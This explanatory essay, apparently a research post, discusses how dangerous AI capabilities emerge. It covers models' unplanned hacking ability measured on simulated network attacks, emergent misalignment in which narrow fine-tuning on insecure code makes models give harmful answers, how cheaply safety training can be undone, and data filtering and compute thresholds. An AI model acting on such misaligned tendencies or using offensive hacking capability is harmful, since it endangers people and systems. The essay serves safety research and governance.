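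It is also unclear what researchers should look for, because they disagree about what a goal is. Belrose and Pope see a goal as a summary of behavior, which comes from many habits that different situations trigger. On this view, a goal has no volume in parameter space apart from that of the behavior it summarizes. Carlsmith thinks a goal can be an explicit part of how a mind works, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

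## What this implies for dangerous capabilities

A model's abilities are easier to test than its goals, which nobody can yet measure. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, might appear with little training in three ways: by chance in an untrained network, as a side effect of training for other things, or through a small change to an already capable model. The measurements all but rule out chance. But models have already gained hacking ability as a side effect, and small changes have made well-behaved models harmful.

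### By chance

A network has to handle text or code before it can help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so the symmetry argument about a 200-token passage limits how common dangerous networks can be. At most one random network in 2^874 predicts a given 200-token passage even moderately well. Running a network with a billion parameters over 200 tokens takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. If someone spent a frontier model's entire compute budget, 10^27 operations, on drawing random networks and testing each one, they could test 2.5 × 10^15 networks, or about 2^51. A budget a million times larger would raise that to only about 2^71.

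Some skills, such as balancing a pole or playing Frostbite, are easy enough that randomly chosen parameters can produce them, but it is hard to think of a dangerous skill that easy. Short training runs do far better than random choice, but they currently produce models like GPT-2 or a Sudoku solver. Abilities can also improve suddenly late in training, as in sparse parity, but by then the network has already trained for a long time.

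### Hacking ability that nobody trained for

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, largely because of how well it could hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

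The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws in widely used software. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something unauthorized.

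| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym flaws exploited as intended | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | none | 3 of 10 |

Part of the jump comes from how attacks are scored, as with other abilities that appear abruptly. The average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 97% would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 38%. The jump is still real, because an attacker cares about completing the attack.

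AISI's network was also an easy target. It had no active defenders, the model started with access to it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

An ability that nobody planned can still take a lot of computation to produce. Models of this class probably take around 10^27 operations to train. A model "not explicitly trained" to hack may also have had a lot of closely related training, since finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one in order to exploit it. These cases suggest that hacking ability is common among networks that program very well, even though such networks are extremely rare in parameter space. GPT-5.5, which was trained separately by a different company, OpenAI, also completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

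### How well developers predicted it

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

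So forecasters predicted the direction correctly but not the speed. Anthropic's researchers also misjudged the speed in a test where models steal simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). They expected the exponential growth in the amount stolen to level off eventually, but Cheng and colleagues found that the doubling time fell from 1.1 months to 0.7.

Anthropic noticed the model's general strength during training and held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The model's hacking ability was harder to measure because no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough when the model came out. Anthropic also disclosed in the model's system card, its published safety report, that it had found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

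The size of the surprise depends on what one measures. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in writing exploits but not in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations more than tripled in May 2026 from the 2025 baseline, but those organizations were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gives even odds that they have been. He adds that capability gains that follow a straight line on a graph can still cause a huge jump in practical impact.

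Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group. This was a measurement of a finished or nearly finished model, though, not a forecast made before training.

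### Narrow training, broad harm

A small change from fine-tuning can make a capable model give harmful answers on topics outside the fine-tuning data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples to have the user ask for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone didn't cause it.

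The change to the weights can be tiny. Later work produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and *An Emergent Mirage* uses the same setup with Qwen2.5 14B. For one of that model's larger weight matrices, such an adapter has about 19,000 parameters, compared with nearly 15 billion in the whole model.

The reported rates depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), another language model grades each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, which excludes most nonsense. The rate also excludes refusals, so a model that refused half of 960 requests and gave 48 misaligned answers would have a rate of 10%, although only 5% of its responses were misaligned.

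These experiments changed the models' tendencies rather than their abilities. GPT-4o could already write a villain's dialogue if asked. An update can be small when it only has to make one familiar kind of answer more likely than another. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence about new dangerous abilities, but strong evidence that a capable model's good conduct can depend on a very small part of its weights.

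### Safe behavior under weight noise

Random changes to the weights harm a model's safety much less than training on bad examples does. In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that had been through safety training. The models kept refusing harmful requests until the noise passed a certain level, and then their safety collapsed. The researchers called the region where the models stay safe a safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the basin's edge as sharp, with little gradual decline.

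Peng and colleagues' measure of a basin's size, called VISAGE, is roughly the average of

100% − S

over many random changes, where S is the share of harmful requests that the changed model fails to handle safely. The 2026 paper averages over 100 random directions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to benchmark scores in general and expresses a basin's size as an amount of Gaussian noise.

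A large basin is reassuring about accidental changes to a model, such as rounding its weights, but not about deliberate ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the component of a random change along any direction chosen in advance is typically about 1/√(7 × 10^9) of the change's length, or one part in 84,000. A model could therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still become harmful after a tiny step in the wrong direction. Even if a hundred random directions produced no failures, up to about 3% of directions could still be harmful. *AsFT* (2025) argues that the basin is narrow in some directions.

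Training finds those directions easily. Anyone who has a model's weights can usually undo its safety training at little cost.

### Knowledge that isn't nearby

A small change can bring out what a model has already learned, but may not be able to teach it something new. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents.

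They measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to such threats. Picking the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder version, where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities didn't suffer.

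The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore any of the knowledge, which suggests it was missing rather than hidden.

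Counting bits makes this result less surprising. Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts, and each takes ten bits to specify given everything else the model knows, for a total of 10,000 bits. If nothing in the model favors the true facts over false ones, a random change gets them all right with probability 2^(−10,000). A RandOpt search provides only about twelve bits, so the rest have to come from data. Whether to refuse or comply is closer to a single choice, which may be why so little training can reverse it.

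O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, from propensities such as toxicity. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a high barrier either. The models were originally trained on about 1,800 times as many. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also use the missing information when the prompt included it. The experiments covered one subject and one model size, and a better attempt at retraining might have succeeded.

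Results for models of biological sequences are more mixed. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues retrained a genome model and partly restored an ability its developers had tried to prevent by filtering. On a prediction task where guessing scores 0.5, the retrained model scored 0.59, while a specialized tool scored 0.8. On sequences it had never seen, its median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model retrained on harmless sequences reached 3.73, and the difference between the two retrained models was not statistically significant. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) reports that traces of filtered knowledge may remain in such models' representations. In October 2026, AISI concluded that filtering worked for protein models but that its effect would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

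### Why filtering may do less against hacking

Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because it depends less on facts that appear only in documents about hacking. Someone who understands how programs work can often figure out how to break one, and a model can't be good at programming without that understanding. If Carlini and colleagues are right that hacking ability comes from general gains in coding and reasoning, removing it entirely would make the model much less useful.

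Software also provides feedback. A model can run a program and use the result to try again, so it can rediscover things that were left out of its training data. A model that answers questions about laboratory work can't test its answers this way.

However, the difference may be smaller than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested recall with multiple-choice questions, rather than the ability to complete practical tasks. A model that has lost many facts might keep more practical ability in biology than its recall suggests.

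### Training compute as a trigger for oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law of 2025 places special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds as a first filter, because compute is easy to measure, developers know it before training starts, and it tracks general ability reasonably well. They didn't want compute alone to determine which precautions a developer must take. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold will soon apply to the wrong models.

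The evidence on random and briefly trained networks supports Heim and Koessler, because broad abilities don't appear without a lot of compute, though that compute may have gone into a different model. A developer who starts from released weights or trains on a stronger model's answers may need only a small training run. The European Commission's guidelines count someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06%, and training GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples that made it misaligned would have used a far smaller share.

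Algorithmic progress also makes any fixed compute threshold less effective, because training a model of the same ability takes less compute each year. Narrow models may need a lower threshold from the start. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

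### How much room evaluations should leave

A test before release measures what a model can do with one set of tools, one budget and one version of the weights. AISI limits its main hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. With the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. In the simulated computer networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

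The weights can also improve after the first test. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, though the difference could be chance. But in three of ten attempts it also completed a second network attack, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

O'Brien and colleagues note that attempts to bring out bad behavior give only a lower bound on the worst case. Black and colleagues therefore want "rule-out" evaluations, which would have to show with enough confidence that a harmful ability is absent or acceptably unlikely. Failed attempts alone rarely show this. Ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can check the results can rely on a much lower rate, since a method that works 1% of the time has over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

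The right margin depends on who will have the model. If a company keeps the weights, it can test again after every change and withdraw the model if it finds a dangerous capability. If it publishes the weights, the margin has to cover everything people might later do to the model. Random search near the weights requires little extra margin, since the best single networks it finds are usually only slightly better than the original. Further training and larger budgets for each task can require much more.

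### Released weights and the cost of pretraining

Pretraining is still a serious obstacle for anyone starting from scratch. The 10^27 estimate is based on three months on 200,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $1.3 billion at the rental price nanochat's users pay, not counting failed runs, data or staff. After three years, the same run would cost $1.3 million if costs fell tenfold a year, or about $320 million if they fell 1.6-fold a year, the NanoGPT speedrun's rate.

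Someone who downloads a capable model doesn't have to repeat the selection that made it capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model it had tested by mid-2026, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Running the models is also cheap. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

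Open weights have benefits, which AISI also lists. People can run the models privately, adapt them and keep using them after a provider would have withdrawn them, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. But a developer who has released a model can't monitor its use, fix the safeguards on every copy or take it back. AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

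That time may be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) is consistent with that estimate.

Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few safeguards that stay in the weights after release. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research organization GovAI judges that, at least when the missing data are public, filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse a biological model rather than stopping them. Retraining a model on the missing data has so far taken time and skill, but coding agents could reduce the need for both.
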